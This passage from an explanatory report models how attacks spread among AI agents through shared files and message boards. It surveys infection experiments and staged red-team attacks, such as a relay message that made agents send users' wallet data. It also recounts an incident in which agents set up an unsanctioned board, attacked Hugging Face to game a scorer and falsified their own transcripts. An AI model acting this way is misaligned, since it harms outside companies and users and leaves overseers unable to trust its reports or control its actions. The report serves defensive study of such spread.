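| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 76% | 90–100% |

In the large scenarios, the longest chains with GPT-5.6 Luna had three to eight hops. That model's figure of 60% to 80% comes from only three runs. The small scenarios had seven or eight assistants on average, so 38% is about three assistants. The large scenarios also had more starting points, more time and a different network, and the effects of these differences can't be separated. The extra starting points may have mattered less than they seem to, because in 10 of the 12 large runs most of the infected assistants traced back to one of the three files.

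The researchers also designed the large scenarios so that an outbreak wouldn't run out of contacts early or trivially infect everyone. Between 65% and 80% of the assistants were within three hops of a starting point, and every assistant could be reached through at least two independent files. A real office might have whole departments that exchange nothing, so the large runs can't show how often an outbreak would die out in such an office.

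Infections in the large scenarios rose almost in a straight line, by about one assistant every two time steps, rather than following a logistic curve. Here a fixed schedule allowed at most eight tasks per time step, however many assistants were infected. In Gu and colleagues' simulation, every infected agent chatted in every round, so more infected agents meant more chances to infect.

Harmful instructions spread somewhat less than other content. Most of the attacker's claims were harmless preferences or false beliefs. When the attacker instead used instructions that would weaken security, leak data or falsify records, the share of infected assistants in the small scenarios fell from 38% to 27% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 98% to 91% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

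### The networks behind the outbreaks

The researchers used logs to reconstruct a contact network for each of the 12 large runs. They drew a link from one assistant to another whenever the second read a file the first had written. Each run had between 77 and 148 of these one-way links, out of 870 possible among 30 assistants.

To trace who had infected whom, the researchers looked at the files each assistant had read before it became infected. They attributed the infection to the last file that either came from an infected assistant or was one of the original three files. Timing alone can pick the wrong file, but of the 24 attributed files that their judging model had examined, 23 contained the attack.

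Well-connected assistants became infected earlier in 11 of the 12 runs because the schedule gave them earlier and more frequent tasks. They were not noticeably easier to infect. Among assistants with at least five tasks, 93% of those with many readers and 92% of those with few eventually adopted the claim.

That finding may not hold for smaller outbreaks. When more than 90% of both groups become infected, position can make little difference. If an outbreak stops early, it never reaches the assistants that would have been exposed late, so timing affects which assistants are infected. Of the 42 assistants that stayed uninfected in the large runs, 25 had never read a file that the judging model had judged infected. Of the other 17, 15 were running on GPT-5.6 Luna.

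An infected assistant's position in the network also affected how far it spread the attack. The three largest spreaders infected 19, 16 and 12 others directly, and each was the most widely read assistant in its run.

Infected files kept outbreaks going. In one DeepSeek-V4-Pro run, a single file directly infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps, and 22 of the run's 30 infections traced back to it. In another, an assistant read one of the original infected files without adopting the claim. Three other assistants later read the same file, and they and the assistants downstream of them accounted for 25 of the run's 28 infections. In a model where only agents can be infectious, that chain would have ended when the first assistant resisted the claim.

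In the small scenarios, measures of network shape, such as density and the average number of contacts, had almost no correlation with the share of assistants infected across all four models. But all of those networks were connected random graphs, and the researchers expect widely read assistants to play a central role in networks with stronger hubs.

### Without the outside service

These file-sharing results all relied on the attacker's outside service, which restored the harmful text in each new file. In a test without the service, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 30 of the small scenarios, the attack infected at least one assistant in 38% of runs. It reached a second hop in 30% of runs and a third in 12%. On average it infected 21% of the assistants, or one or two in a typical scenario.

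These figures use a stricter definition, which also requires the assistant's memory to keep the instruction to pass the claim on. The model was different too, and the search for an effective attack was modest, so the gap between 21% and the earlier results doesn't measure the effect of the service alone.

The attack faded mainly because assistants left it out of what they wrote. Assistants that had the harmful text in memory omitted it from 32% of their new files at the first hop and from about 65% at the second and third. When they included the instruction to pass the text on, they usually copied it word for word. Blocking assistants from contacting unknown services would disable the stronger version of the attack but not the weaker one.

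### Which parts of a spread model these experiments measure

| Experiment | Who meets whom | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | New random pairs each round | Infected share over time, which depends on the transmission and recovery probabilities |
| Lee and Tiwari, towns | New random pairs each turn | Time to full infection, and die-out when agents stop recalling the text |
| Lee and Tiwari, pipelines | A fixed line of agents | Chance that an attack gets through the whole line |
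| Papadopoulos and colleagues, teams | Two layouts of six agents | Share of the team that adopts a belief |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues, chains | One clean partner per meeting | Transmission probability per meeting, with failures split between sender and receiver |
| *Share-Borne AI Virus* | A written schedule of file tasks | Exposure, adoption, chain length, outbreak size and reproduction number |

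*Share-Borne AI Virus* comes closest to measuring a whole outbreak. Assistants infected in the first 15 time steps of the large runs each infected an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others, depending on the model. The typical delay between an assistant's infection and the infections it caused was 10 time steps. These estimates rest on only 19 to 30 early infections per model, and one assistant that infected 19 others raised the highest average. The delay mostly reflects how often the schedule gave each assistant a task.

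Recovery is the least developed part of these experiments. In the small scenarios of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, infected assistants almost always kept the claim in memory for as long as 15 time steps, and nobody cleaned them. This resembles a model without recovery, in which an outbreak stops only when it runs out of contacts or the attack fails to spread. The experiment can't show what would happen if technicians reset infected assistants while infected files remained in use.

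The transmission rates in both 2026 studies are for strong attacks, because the researchers selected payloads for their ability to spread. The rates are weak evidence of how often an accidental error would travel as far. *Share-Borne AI Virus* also did not test the strongest available models. The researchers stopped searching for an effective attack on Grok 4.6 because of the cost, when about a fifth of the trial runs were reaching a second hop. Every assistant in a run used the same model. In an office that uses several models, an assistant running on a resistant one could break chains that pass through it.

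The researchers chose the contact pattern in every one of these experiments, and that choice can decide whether an outbreak grows.

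## Has contagion been observed outside such experiments?

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI communicated in a way that nobody had planned. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit known software flaws, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. Each agent had its own task and was supposed to work alone, but all of them installed software from the same internal store, and some began leaving messages for one another there. About 1,200 agents used this unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

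OpenAI described the incident in an August 2026 technical report and let outside researchers examine the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, analysed more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

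### How the attack gathered participants

An agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 started the board on the evening of 8 July. It had concluded that its task was impossible and asked other agents for ideas. Three hours after its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours, the totals were 76 agents and 1,953 messages, so growth had slowed. Many more agents joined after OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July. The number of participants therefore depended on OpenAI's launch schedule as well as on any spread between agents.

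Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because an estimated 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's target programs can't be exploited in the required way. They looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. Some hoped that private data at Hugging Face would reveal how the scorer worked. Early on 11 July, one agent gained access to some of the company's data. A second agent reproduced the result and posted it on the board.

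The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. The 90% figure covers 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, some of which may have taken part only briefly. It is higher than 700 out of 1,200, probably because the 1,200 include agents that used the board only before or after the main attack.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped running at once, including all eleven that the investigators ranked as the main coordinators. The investigators think an outside process stopped them. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. The figure of 700 is therefore a poor guide to how large such an outbreak would become if nothing interrupted it.

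### Transmission, common inputs and independent discovery

Hundreds of agents doing the same thing does not establish contagion. The agents may have received the same task, or run on a model that learned the behavior in training. They may also have found the same idea separately, since similar agents with similar problems tend to try similar solutions. Wu and colleagues, whose audit of test software found possible hidden links between agents, considered these alternatives when they asked how OpenAI's agents came to use the same boards. They concluded that convergence alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

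More detailed records can, because the explanations predict different things.

| Evidence | Transmission | Common input | Independent discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Agents adopt the behaviour after reading an earlier adopter's message | Agents adopt it after receiving the input, whatever they have read | Some agents adopt it before any contact |
| Details | Copies share names, code and mistakes | Details match the common input | Methods and wording vary |
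| Agents that never saw the board | Few adopt | About as many adopt | Some adopt, at a rate that doesn't depend on the board |
| Closing the board | New adoptions stop | New adoptions continue | New adoptions continue |

The order of events is easy to mistake for evidence of contagion. An agent that reads a message and then joins an attack might have been about to attack anyway. Several explanations can also be true at once, so it helps to test each behaviour separately.

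### Which behaviours spread in the Hugging Face incident

Agents invented the message board more than once. According to OpenAI, an agent in a training run in May left a note in the software store asking others for a missing file, and a day later other agents began to find such notes. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the store, which erased the messages. Two days later, PHASEONE10841 started a board in the new ExploitGym run, unaware that other agents there had already set one up. Because boards reappeared after the old messages were erased, agents probably had not learned to use them only by reading those messages.

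Training may explain why it returned. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI says it trained while an unintended board was available. The model may have learned to look for other agents in the store, in which case every session of the model would have started with the same tendency. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate this because the effects of training were outside their agreed scope. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the influence of particular training runs among the questions METR wants future investigations to answer.

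The impossible tasks were also a common cause of the agents' urge to cheat. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, 25 as acting on a direct assignment or division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully. One agent gave both the impossible task and its peers' behaviour as reasons to carry on: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

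In May, an agent in an unrelated training run had already searched Hugging Face's website for a missing file. But Wijk and colleagues trace the initial search in July for a way into Hugging Face to a request that PHASEONE10841 posted and others took up.

The evidence for transmission is strongest for the attack itself. Hundreds of agents left other projects after one result appeared on the board. One of them, MARB051, saw the result, dropped its earlier work, posted an alert and set up a place on the board to organise the attack. Another agent had therefore affected MARB051, which could then affect others, as the definition of contagion requires. Agents that reached the board later usually joined the attack very quickly.

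Agents on the board first came up with personal mailboxes independently, then began copying them. One agent created a mailbox on 9 July, but nobody posted in it. About five hours later, a second agent created one, apparently without knowing of the first. Eight hours after that, another mailbox appeared, and within about seven minutes another agent had inspected it and decided to adopt the convention. By the end of 13 July, mailboxes contained more than 19,000 messages.

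At least three agents also seem to have separately developed ways to falsify parts of their own transcripts, but their methods didn't spread. Another agent then posted ready-made code with instructions, and others reproduced it. The investigators found falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. Even if all 96 belonged to the 533 agents mentioned above, that would be only 18% of them, compared with over 90% for joining the attack. A model of this incident would need a different transmission probability for each behaviour, even though the agents and the board were the same.

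The board also let ideas spread between agents that never ran at the same time. After 13 July, a later group of agents found the old messages and began signing messages with a method the first group had developed. Technical resets returned some agents to an earlier state of memory but left the board intact, so an agent could lose an idea and then pick it up again by reading the board. An SIS model allows this kind of reinfection, although the investigators did not measure how often it happened. One agent found messages that it had written but did not remember sending.

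### The missing comparison group

The investigators could usually tell who had written a message. In a random sample of 100 messages, they found the exact action that produced 93 and identified a likely author for six more. They also estimated when agents acted. The median error was about 12 seconds in their main test, but some estimates could be hours off where transcripts contained few clues.

They then matched messages that agents had written with messages that other agents had read, and used an AI model to rate how much each reading changed the reader's behaviour. A modeller could use records like these to build a tree of who influenced whom and estimate a reproduction number, but the investigators used them to sort messages by project instead. Building such a tree would also require a rule for dividing credit when an agent had read dozens of messages before it joined.

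A tree still couldn't show what would have happened without the board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, but the investigators had data only on those that had interacted with the board, so there is no published rate of attacks on Hugging Face among the others. The rate of over 90% on the board would be strong evidence of transmission if 2% of the others had tried the attack on their own, but common causes would explain much more of the attack if 60% had.

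Even that comparison could mislead, because the agents that found the board were unusual in that they had often received an impossible task and searched widely for a way around it. A fairer comparison would be between agents that had the same model and task and a similar amount of time left, but differed in whether they found the board. Such pairs may exist, since several agents on the board discovered that others had exactly the same task.

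OpenAI could have begun studying this earlier. It acknowledges in its report that staff investigating a security alert on 27 June found agents using an improvised board, and that the response team advised there was no need to stop the test. In a separate summary, OpenAI acknowledged that the agents in the July incident had communicated through unauthorised channels.

### Messages on a public wiki

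Another group of agents used DSEWiki, a wiki that anyone could read. Wu and colleagues cite a reconstruction of its revision history, which found about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems. The posts included answers and ways to get around restrictions. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents used a public wiki as a shared message board.

The evidence for contagion is weaker here. The number of posts doesn't show how many agents were involved, and a name in a public post is weak evidence of who wrote it. A revision history records who wrote a page and when, but not who read it. If a workaround appears in one post and then in another, the second agent may have copied it, found it elsewhere or worked it out alone. Agents could have found the wiki itself through a web search or a link in their task materials. To settle these questions, investigators would need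 the agents' transcripts, which show what each agent read before it wrote.

### Staged attacks on a live platform

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a test that falls between a laboratory experiment and a real incident. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The researchers staged their attacks on an internal platform where more than 100 agents were already acting for different people. The agents had weeks of conversation history and reputations based on one another's votes. They used a public forum, private messages and a marketplace, and a timer activated each one every few minutes. Microsoft Research also mentions *Agents of Chaos*, an earlier red-teaming exercise with live agents that examined influence between agents, among other risks.

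In one attack, the researchers sent a single message to one agent. The message described a relay game in which each agent had to send back its user's private wallet data, choose another agent from the directory and forward the instructions. All six agents in the test group complied. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. The attack used more than 100 model calls, which the system charged to the agents' users.

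This is contagion, because each affected agent spread the attack to the next without further help from the attacker. But the instructions told each agent to choose only one recipient, so the attack formed a single chain. An agent that followed them exactly would infect at most one other each time it received the message, so the number of agents spreading it at any moment would not grow. An instruction to forward the message to two agents could have produced exponential growth, at least until there were no uninfected agents left. The test therefore shows that a chain can sustain itself among live agents but gives little evidence of how large a branching outbreak would become.

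In a second attack, the researchers manipulated one agent into posting a false claim on the forum that another agent was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few more to upvote the post and add comments. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents. Some agents invented supporting details, including a claim that the target had been "probing for access permissions".

Not all of those 42 agents were infected. At least one objected, calling the thread a witch hunt, and received more downvotes than upvotes. The agent that wrote the original post also wrote 108 of the comments, more than a third of the total, and the researchers directly prompted some of the early support. An estimate of how far the claim spread by itself would have to exclude the original poster and the prompted agents, and count only the others that repeated or supported the claim.

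In a third attack, the researchers controlled three accounts with official-sounding names. These accounts contacted agents about an invented audit and vouched for one another, and many agents disclosed information. Because the accounts reached the victims directly, the number of victims is not evidence of contagion. However, one victim added text from the accounts to its own system prompt, where the text could influence what it later wrote to other agents.

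## How is spread through agents and shared resources modelled?

The records from these incidents cover only one set of conditions, so they can't show how far the attack on Hugging Face would have spread if OpenAI had reset the agents twice as often, or if the board's messages had been deleted every night. Estimating that requires a model with explicit rates. Many such models build on the contact process, in which infected nodes infect their neighbours and recover at random times. *Contact Interactions on a Lattice* (Harris, 1974) studies this process on a grid of points, where a point can become infected only if a neighbouring point already is.

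### The contact process

An infected node recovers at rate γ and infects each of its clean neighbours at rate β. At a rate of 0.5 a day, an event has about a 0.5% chance of happening in any hundredth of a day, and the average wait is two days. A node that recovers can become infected again, so this is an SIS model on a network. Here β is the rate for a single link, whereas in the simplest SIS model it was the total rate at which an infected node infects others when all of them are clean.

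In the earlier office example, with two new infections a day and recovery after a day on average, the simplest SIS model predicts that half the office stays infected forever. But the number of infected assistants varies by chance, and the infection ends if that number reaches zero.

On a finite network, the infection always dies out eventually. *Exponential rate for the contact process extinction time* (Schapira and Valesin, 2018) gives a short proof. Each day there is at least some fixed chance, above zero, that every infected node recovers and none infects another, so this must happen eventually. The proof also puts an upper limit on the average wait, but for this office of twenty the limit is about 10²⁶ days, too large to be useful for planning.

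When everyone is linked to everyone else, the average wait can be worked out exactly. The table is for an office where everyone is infected at the start and recovery takes a day on average.

| Colleagues one assistant would infect per day | Office of 20 | Office of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 days | 6 days |
| 2 | 98 days | 8.6 years |

Doubling the size of the office makes the infection last about a day longer at the lower rate and about 32 times as long at the higher rate. An infection that lasts 8.6 years before ending by chance is effectively permanent for anyone running the office.

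Mountford, Mourrat and colleagues (2012) proved in *Exponential extinction time of the contact process on finite graphs* that the average lifetime also grows exponentially with the number of nodes on a broad class of networks, if the infection rate is high enough. Schapira and Valesin showed for several kinds of random network that the logarithm of the lifetime, divided by the number of nodes, approaches a constant. Each extra node therefore multiplies the lifetime by roughly the same factor, which is about 1.19 in the office example.

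Mountford and colleagues found that the lifetime of a long-lived infection on large networks of this kind follows an exponential distribution, so knowing how long the infection has already lasted does not help predict how much longer it will last.

### Where the threshold lies

On a general network, the threshold between short-lived and long-lived infections depends on how the links are arranged. *Optimal Resource Allocation for Network Protection Against Spreading Processes* (Preciado, Zargham and colleagues, 2013) contains the usual derivation. Its model gives each node its own rates, but the steps are easier to follow when all nodes have the same rates.

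Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that node *i* is infected, and let *a*ᵢⱼ be 1 if node *j* can infect node *i* and 0 if it can't. For *j* to infect *i*, *j* must be infected while *i* is clean. The exact probability of that combination depends on how the states of the two nodes are related. The mean-field approximation treats them as independent, so the probability becomes (1 − *p*ᵢ)*p*ⱼ, and

d*p*ᵢ/d*t* = β(1 − *p*ᵢ) Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ*p*ⱼ − γ*p*ᵢ

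Early in an outbreak every *p* is small, so 1 − *p*ᵢ is close to one and

d*p*ᵢ/d*t* ≈ β Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ*p*ⱼ − γ*p*ᵢ

The numbers *a*ᵢⱼ form a table called the adjacency matrix. Multiplying a list of infection probabilities by this matrix replaces each node's value with the sum of its neighbours' values. If the values start in the right proportions, this multiplies them all by the same factor. The largest such factor is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, Λ. An infection spread over the network in the proportions that correspond to Λ grows at rate βΛ − γ. The threshold is therefore βΛ/γ = 1, above which the infection grows and below which it shrinks.

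If every node has *d* links, Λ equals *d*. The threshold is then easy to interpret, because an infected node has *d* neighbours and infects each at rate β for an average time of 1/γ. When some nodes have many more links than others, Λ is larger than the average degree, and large hubs can make it much larger.

Half of this result holds for the random process itself, not just for the approximation. *The Effect of Network Topology on the Spread of Epidemics* (Ganesh, Massoulié and Towsley) proved that if βΛ/γ is below one, an infection on *n* nodes lasts on average at most (ln *n* + 1)/(γ − βΛ). For the office of twenty at the lower infection rate, this limit is 8 days, and the exact average is 5. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* (Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié, 2006) found that the same condition keeps outbreaks small when recovered computers are immune.

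Above the threshold, the approximation is less reliable. It ignores the fact that when one assistant infects another, the second can't infect the first until the first recovers. It also ignores the possibility that the infection dies out by chance. Both errors are large for two assistants that are linked only to each other. If each recovers after a day on average and infects the other at a rate of two a day, the approximation predicts that the infection will last forever, with each assistant infected half of the time. In the real process, the infection lasts 2.5 days on average even if both start infected.

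In a star, where one hub is linked to many outer nodes, Λ is the square root of the number of outer nodes. Ganesh and colleagues proved that on large stars an infection still dies out quickly when β is, say, three times the threshold value.

A value below one is therefore good evidence that an infection will die out, but a value somewhat above one is only a warning that it may persist. It is less clear how large a network must be for the approximation to be accurate. Preciado and colleagues described the conditions for accuracy as an open research question. According to *General SIS Diffusion Process with Indirect Spreading Pathways on a Hypergraph* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the error is usually tolerable with several hundred nodes, which is far more than an office of twenty has.

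### Two models with the same name

Much of the physics literature uses "contact process" for a different model than probability theorists do. *Discrete-time Markov chain approach to contact-based disease spreading in complex networks* (Gómez, Arenas and colleagues, 2009) uses the name for a model in which an infected node contacts one neighbour at a time. If the node contacts all of its neighbours at every step, the paper calls the model a "reactive process". *The influence of the network topology on epidemic spreading* (2011) makes the same distinction. The physicists' reactive process is therefore close to the probability theorists' contact process.

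How a model sets transmission rates affects whether extra links are dangerous. If each link transmits at a fixed rate β, a node with twice as many links infects others twice as fast. In the contact process used in physics, a node instead has a fixed total rate *c*. Each link to its *d* neighbours transmits at rate *c*/*d*, so extra links lower the rate per link without raising the total.

Under the divided rate, each infected node early in an outbreak causes new infections at rate *c*, whoever its neighbours are, and recovers at rate γ. The expected number of infected nodes therefore changes at rate *c* − γ per infected node, so the threshold is *c* = γ on any network in which every node has someone to infect. Gómez and colleagues reached the same result through the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of contact probabilities. When a node divides its contacts, each row of that matrix sums to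 one, so the largest eigenvalue is always one.

The office layouts from earlier show how far apart the two rules can be. Assistants again recover after a day on average.

| Layout of the office | Λ | Threshold for a fixed rate per link (per day) | Threshold for a divided total rate (per day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One store for all twenty | 19 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Four team folders | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Four folders, one assistant using all of them | 6.7 | 0.15 | 1 |
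| One store that only five assistants can write to | 4 | 0.25 | 4.75 |

Splitting the store into team folders makes an outbreak five times harder to sustain if the rate per link is fixed, but doesn't change the threshold if the rate is divided. The last row differs because fifteen of the assistants can't infect anyone, so only the five writers can keep an infection going. Each writer has four other writers to infect, and if it divides its effort among all nineteen colleagues, it uses most of it on assistants that can't pass the infection on. This layout makes an outbreak harder to sustain, but all twenty assistants can still catch the claim.

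In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) applied both rules to a model of false claims spreading among language-model agents. They simulated 21,000 outbreaks among 32 agents and counted an outbreak as large if at least seven agents repeated the claim. When the rate per link was fixed and an exposed agent had a one in three chance of adopting the claim, raising the number of contacts per agent from 16 to 30 increased the share of large outbreaks from 4.6% to 19.6%.

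With a fixed total for each sender, the reproduction number did not depend on how many contacts the agents had. But the share of large outbreaks varied between 15.8% and 28.2% when exposed agents adopted the claim two-thirds of the time. The network can therefore affect the size of an outbreak even when it does not affect the threshold.

Niu and colleagues also ran a small test with six copies of grok-4.3, one of which started with a false answer. When it could reach two, four or five others, it infected an average of 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 of them, or a third of the exposed agents in every layout. The prompts gave each agent a reliability score for its own information and for its neighbour's report, and the model followed the scores in all 420 decisions. The researchers had given two of the six agents information that scored lower than the report, so a third was the expected result and not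 a natural rate of persuasion.

Real agents often fall between the two rules. Gómez and colleagues model this case by letting an infected node make a set number of contacts per time step, each with a randomly chosen neighbour. An assistant that sends five messages a day in this way reaches an average of about 3.1 different colleagues if it has 4, about 4.5 if it has 19 and about 4.7 if it has 38. Each extra link therefore adds less to its reach, and eventually almost nothing. On a network of 3,618 airports, they found that nodes had to make about a thousand contacts per step before the results resembled those of the reactive process.

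Spread through a note in a shared store is closer to the fixed rate per link, because an extra reader doesn't make the others less likely to read it. Spread from an agent that can send only a limited number of messages is closer to the divided rate. So is spread to an agent that has time to read only a few files a day, since each extra file lowers the chance that it opens any particular one.

### Adding the resources

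In both versions, an assistant stops infecting others as soon as it recovers. This does not hold in an office with a shared store, where the assistant's note can keep infecting readers after a technician resets the assistant. Epidemiologists have a similar problem with waterborne diseases, in which people contaminate water and the water infects other people. Cui and colleagues explain that the usual solution is to model the water's contamination level separately. The same approach works for files, memories and message boards.

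An agent-resource model needs four rates. An infected agent contaminates each clean resource it uses at the write rate *w*. A contaminated resource infects each clean agent that uses it at the read rate *r*, which combines how often the agent opens the resource and how often it adopts what it finds. Agents recover at rate γ, and resources become clean at rate δ.

Let *x*ᵢ be the probability that agent *i* is infected, let *y*ⱼ be the probability that resource *j* is contaminated, and let *b*ᵢⱼ be 1 if agent *i* uses resource *j* and 0 otherwise. The mean-field equations are then

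d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *r*(1 − *x*ᵢ) Σⱼ *b*ᵢⱼ*y*ⱼ − γ*x*ᵢ

d*y*ⱼ/d*t* = *w*(1 − *y*ⱼ) Σᵢ *b*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ − δ*y*ⱼ

Early in an outbreak, 1 − *x*ᵢ and 1 − *y*ⱼ are again close to one. Write *B* for the table of the *b*ᵢⱼ, with a row for each agent and a column for each resource, and *B*ᵀ for its transpose, the same table with rows and columns swapped. If infection and contamination both grow at rate *s*, the equations become

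(*s* + γ)*x* = *rBy* and (*s* + δ)*y* = *wB*ᵀ*x*

Substituting one into the other removes the resources:

(*s* + γ)(*s* + δ)*x* = *wrBB*ᵀ*x*

So (*s* + γ)(*s* + δ) must equal *wr* times an eigenvalue of *BB*ᵀ. The growth rate *s* can be positive only if *wr* times the largest eigenvalue is greater than γδ. The ratio of *wr* times the largest eigenvalue to γδ is therefore a reproduction number with a threshold of one.

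The matrix *BB*ᵀ resembles the contact network. Each off-diagonal entry is the number of resources that two agents share, and each diagonal entry is the number of resources that one agent uses. If every agent uses *k* resources and every resource has *m* users, the largest eigenvalue of *BB*ᵀ is *k* × *m*.

Suppose each agent uses 3 resources and each resource has 20 users. The write and read rates are both 0.05 a day, agents recover at a rate of 0.5 a day and resources become clean at a rate of 0.1 a day. The reproduction number is

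0.05 × 0.05 × 60 / (0.5 × 0.1) = 3.0

An infected agent stays infected for two days on average and contaminates 3 × 0.05 × 2 = 0.3 resources in that time, so most infected agents recover without contaminating any. A contaminated resource stays contaminated for ten days and infects 20 × 0.05 × 10 = 10 agents. At these rates, the number of infected agents doubles about every five days.

If the office instead cleans its resources at a rate of 1 a day, each contaminated resource infects one agent on average, down from ten. The reproduction number falls to 0.3, and the number of infected agents halves about every two and a half days, even though agents are just as easy to infect and take just as long to recover. To bring the reproduction number below one without faster cleaning, the office would have to cut the average time an agent stays infected from 48 hours to less than 16.

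The effect of adding a resource also depends on whether rates are fixed or divided. Suppose each agent starts using a fourth resource, while each resource still has 20 users. If agents read and write the new resource as often as the others, the reproduction number rises from 3.0 to 4.0. If they divide the same total amount of reading and writing among four resources instead of three, it falls to 2.25, because each agent contaminates as many resources as before but each of those resources infects fewer readers.

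### Transmission back to the source

The figure of 3.0 is too high because it counts transmissions to files and agents that may already carry the claim. An agent that caught the claim from a file can write it back to the same file, which is probably still contaminated. The file can also pass the claim back to the agent that contaminated it, and that agent may still be infected.

Leaving out these returns reduces the count from 3 resources to 2 for each newly infected agent, and from 20 users to 19 for each newly contaminated resource. The eigenvalue falls from 60 to 2 × 19 = 38, and the reproduction number from 3.0 to 1.9. Nearly all of the drop comes from counting one fewer resource. If each agent used only one resource, it would have no other resource to contaminate, so the corrected number would be zero, although everyone who used that resource could still become infected.

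Neither figure is exact. In this example agents usually recover long before anyone cleans the resource, so an agent can recover and then be misled again by its own file. The corrected figure leaves out these reinfections, which prolong an outbreak. But it still counts repeat infections of the same agent by the same resource. If recovered agents were immune, a resource could infect each user only once, and the chance that it did so before someone cleaned it would be 0.05/(0.05 + 0.1), or one in three. With the same correction for writing, the reproduction number would be about 1.2.

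The case for daily cleaning doesn't depend on these corrections, because the uncorrected figure was already 0.3. With slow cleaning, an outbreak that looks certain to grow at 3.0 could easily die out at 1.2.

### Several types of agent

These calculations assume that all agents are alike. When agents differ, modellers use the next-generation matrix. It has a column for each type of infected source and a row for each type that can be infected. Each entry is the mean number of new infections that one source of the column's type causes in the row's type. The reproduction number is the matrix's largest eigenvalue.

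Agents and resources can themselves be the two types. In the example with slow cleaning, the matrix is:

| | From one infected agent | From one contaminated resource |
|---|---|---|
| Newly infected agents | 0 | 10 |
| Newly contaminated resources | 0.3 | 0 |

The largest eigenvalue of the matrix is 1.73, the square root of 3.0, because the matrix counts the steps from agent to resource and from resource to agent as separate generations. Cui and colleagues define their reproduction number this way. Two studies of the same office could therefore report 1.73 and 3.0 without disagreeing, and each number exceeds 1 exactly when the other does.

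The matrix can also combine routes. Suppose the office cleans its resources daily, so that each infected agent infects 0.3 others through files, but it also infects 0.8 others through direct messages. Neither route could sustain an outbreak alone, but together they produce 1.1 new infections per infected agent, which is enough for an outbreak to grow. Someone who tested only one channel would not detect this risk.

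For several types of agent, Wu and colleagues calculate each entry from three quantities that an organisation could measure. They multiply the rate at which an infected agent of one type sends content to agents of another type by the chance that the receiver adopts it, then divide by the sender's recovery rate. For example, if an infected mail assistant sends eight messages a day to coding assistants, each with a 40% chance of infecting its reader, and recovers after half a day on average, the entry is 8 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.6. Hypothetical values for the other entries complete the matrix:

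| | From one infected mail assistant | From one infected coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Newly infected mail assistants | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| Newly infected coding assistants | 1.6 | 0.3 |

A mail assistant infects 2.0 others in total and a coding assistant 0.75. The reproduction number is the average of these two figures, weighted by each type's share of new infections. After a few generations, about 36% of newly infected assistants are mail assistants and 64% are coding assistants, so the reproduction number is 0.36 × 2.0 + 0.64 × 0.75 = 1.2, which is the largest eigenvalue.

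An outbreak can therefore grow even though neither type could sustain it alone. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives a similar example, also based on assumed inputs. Transmission between two types raises the reproduction number to 1.092, and isolating agents and limiting what they store lowers it to 0.381.

If a filter stops three-quarters of the transmissions from mail assistants to coding assistants, the entry of 1.6 becomes 0.4 and the reproduction number falls to about 0.78. When the reproduction number is below one, the matrix also gives the expected size of an outbreak. Wu and colleagues add up the first infected agent, the agents it infects, the agents those infect, and so on. This is the matrix version of the sum 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. With the filter, an outbreak that starts with a mail assistant reaches about 4.6 agents on average, and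 one that starts with a coding assistant reaches about 4.4. The calculation assumes that infected agents never run out of uninfected agents to infect, so it overstates the size of outbreaks in a small office.

### Contacts that work only in groups

In all of these models, a single infected source can infect a clean agent. Some agents may be harder to persuade, and an assistant might reject a claim in one file but accept it when a colleague's message repeats it. Cui and colleagues add group contacts to a model with resources, so that two infected colleagues, or an infected colleague and a contaminated resource, can infect an agent together. They consider group contacts more realistic for information than for disease.

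Group contacts have little effect at the start of an outbreak. If 1% of agents are infected and their states are independent, only about one pair in 10,000 has both members infected. The reproduction number describes this early stage, so it does not include group contacts. Once many agents are infected, such pairs are common, and an outbreak can sustain itself even if the reproduction number is below one.

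A simple case without resources shows how this works. Let *x* be the infected share of a large population in which recovery takes a day on average, and suppose that

d*x*/d*t* = (1 − *x*)(0.5*x* + 4*x*²) − *x*

The term 0.5*x* comes from single contacts and gives a reproduction number of 0.5. The term 4*x*² comes from pairs. The infection dies out if fewer than about 18% of agents are infected, but above that level it grows to about 70% and stays there. Cui and colleagues also give a stricter test that rules out this second outcome. It counts group contacts at full strength from the start, so in this example the rates of 0.5 and 4 would have to add up to less than the recovery rate of one.

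If AI agents respond to groups in this way, the outcome can depend on how many are infected at the start. In the example, one infected agent would pose little danger, but a bad update that misled a fifth of the agents overnight could start an outbreak that continued after the supplier withdrew the update.

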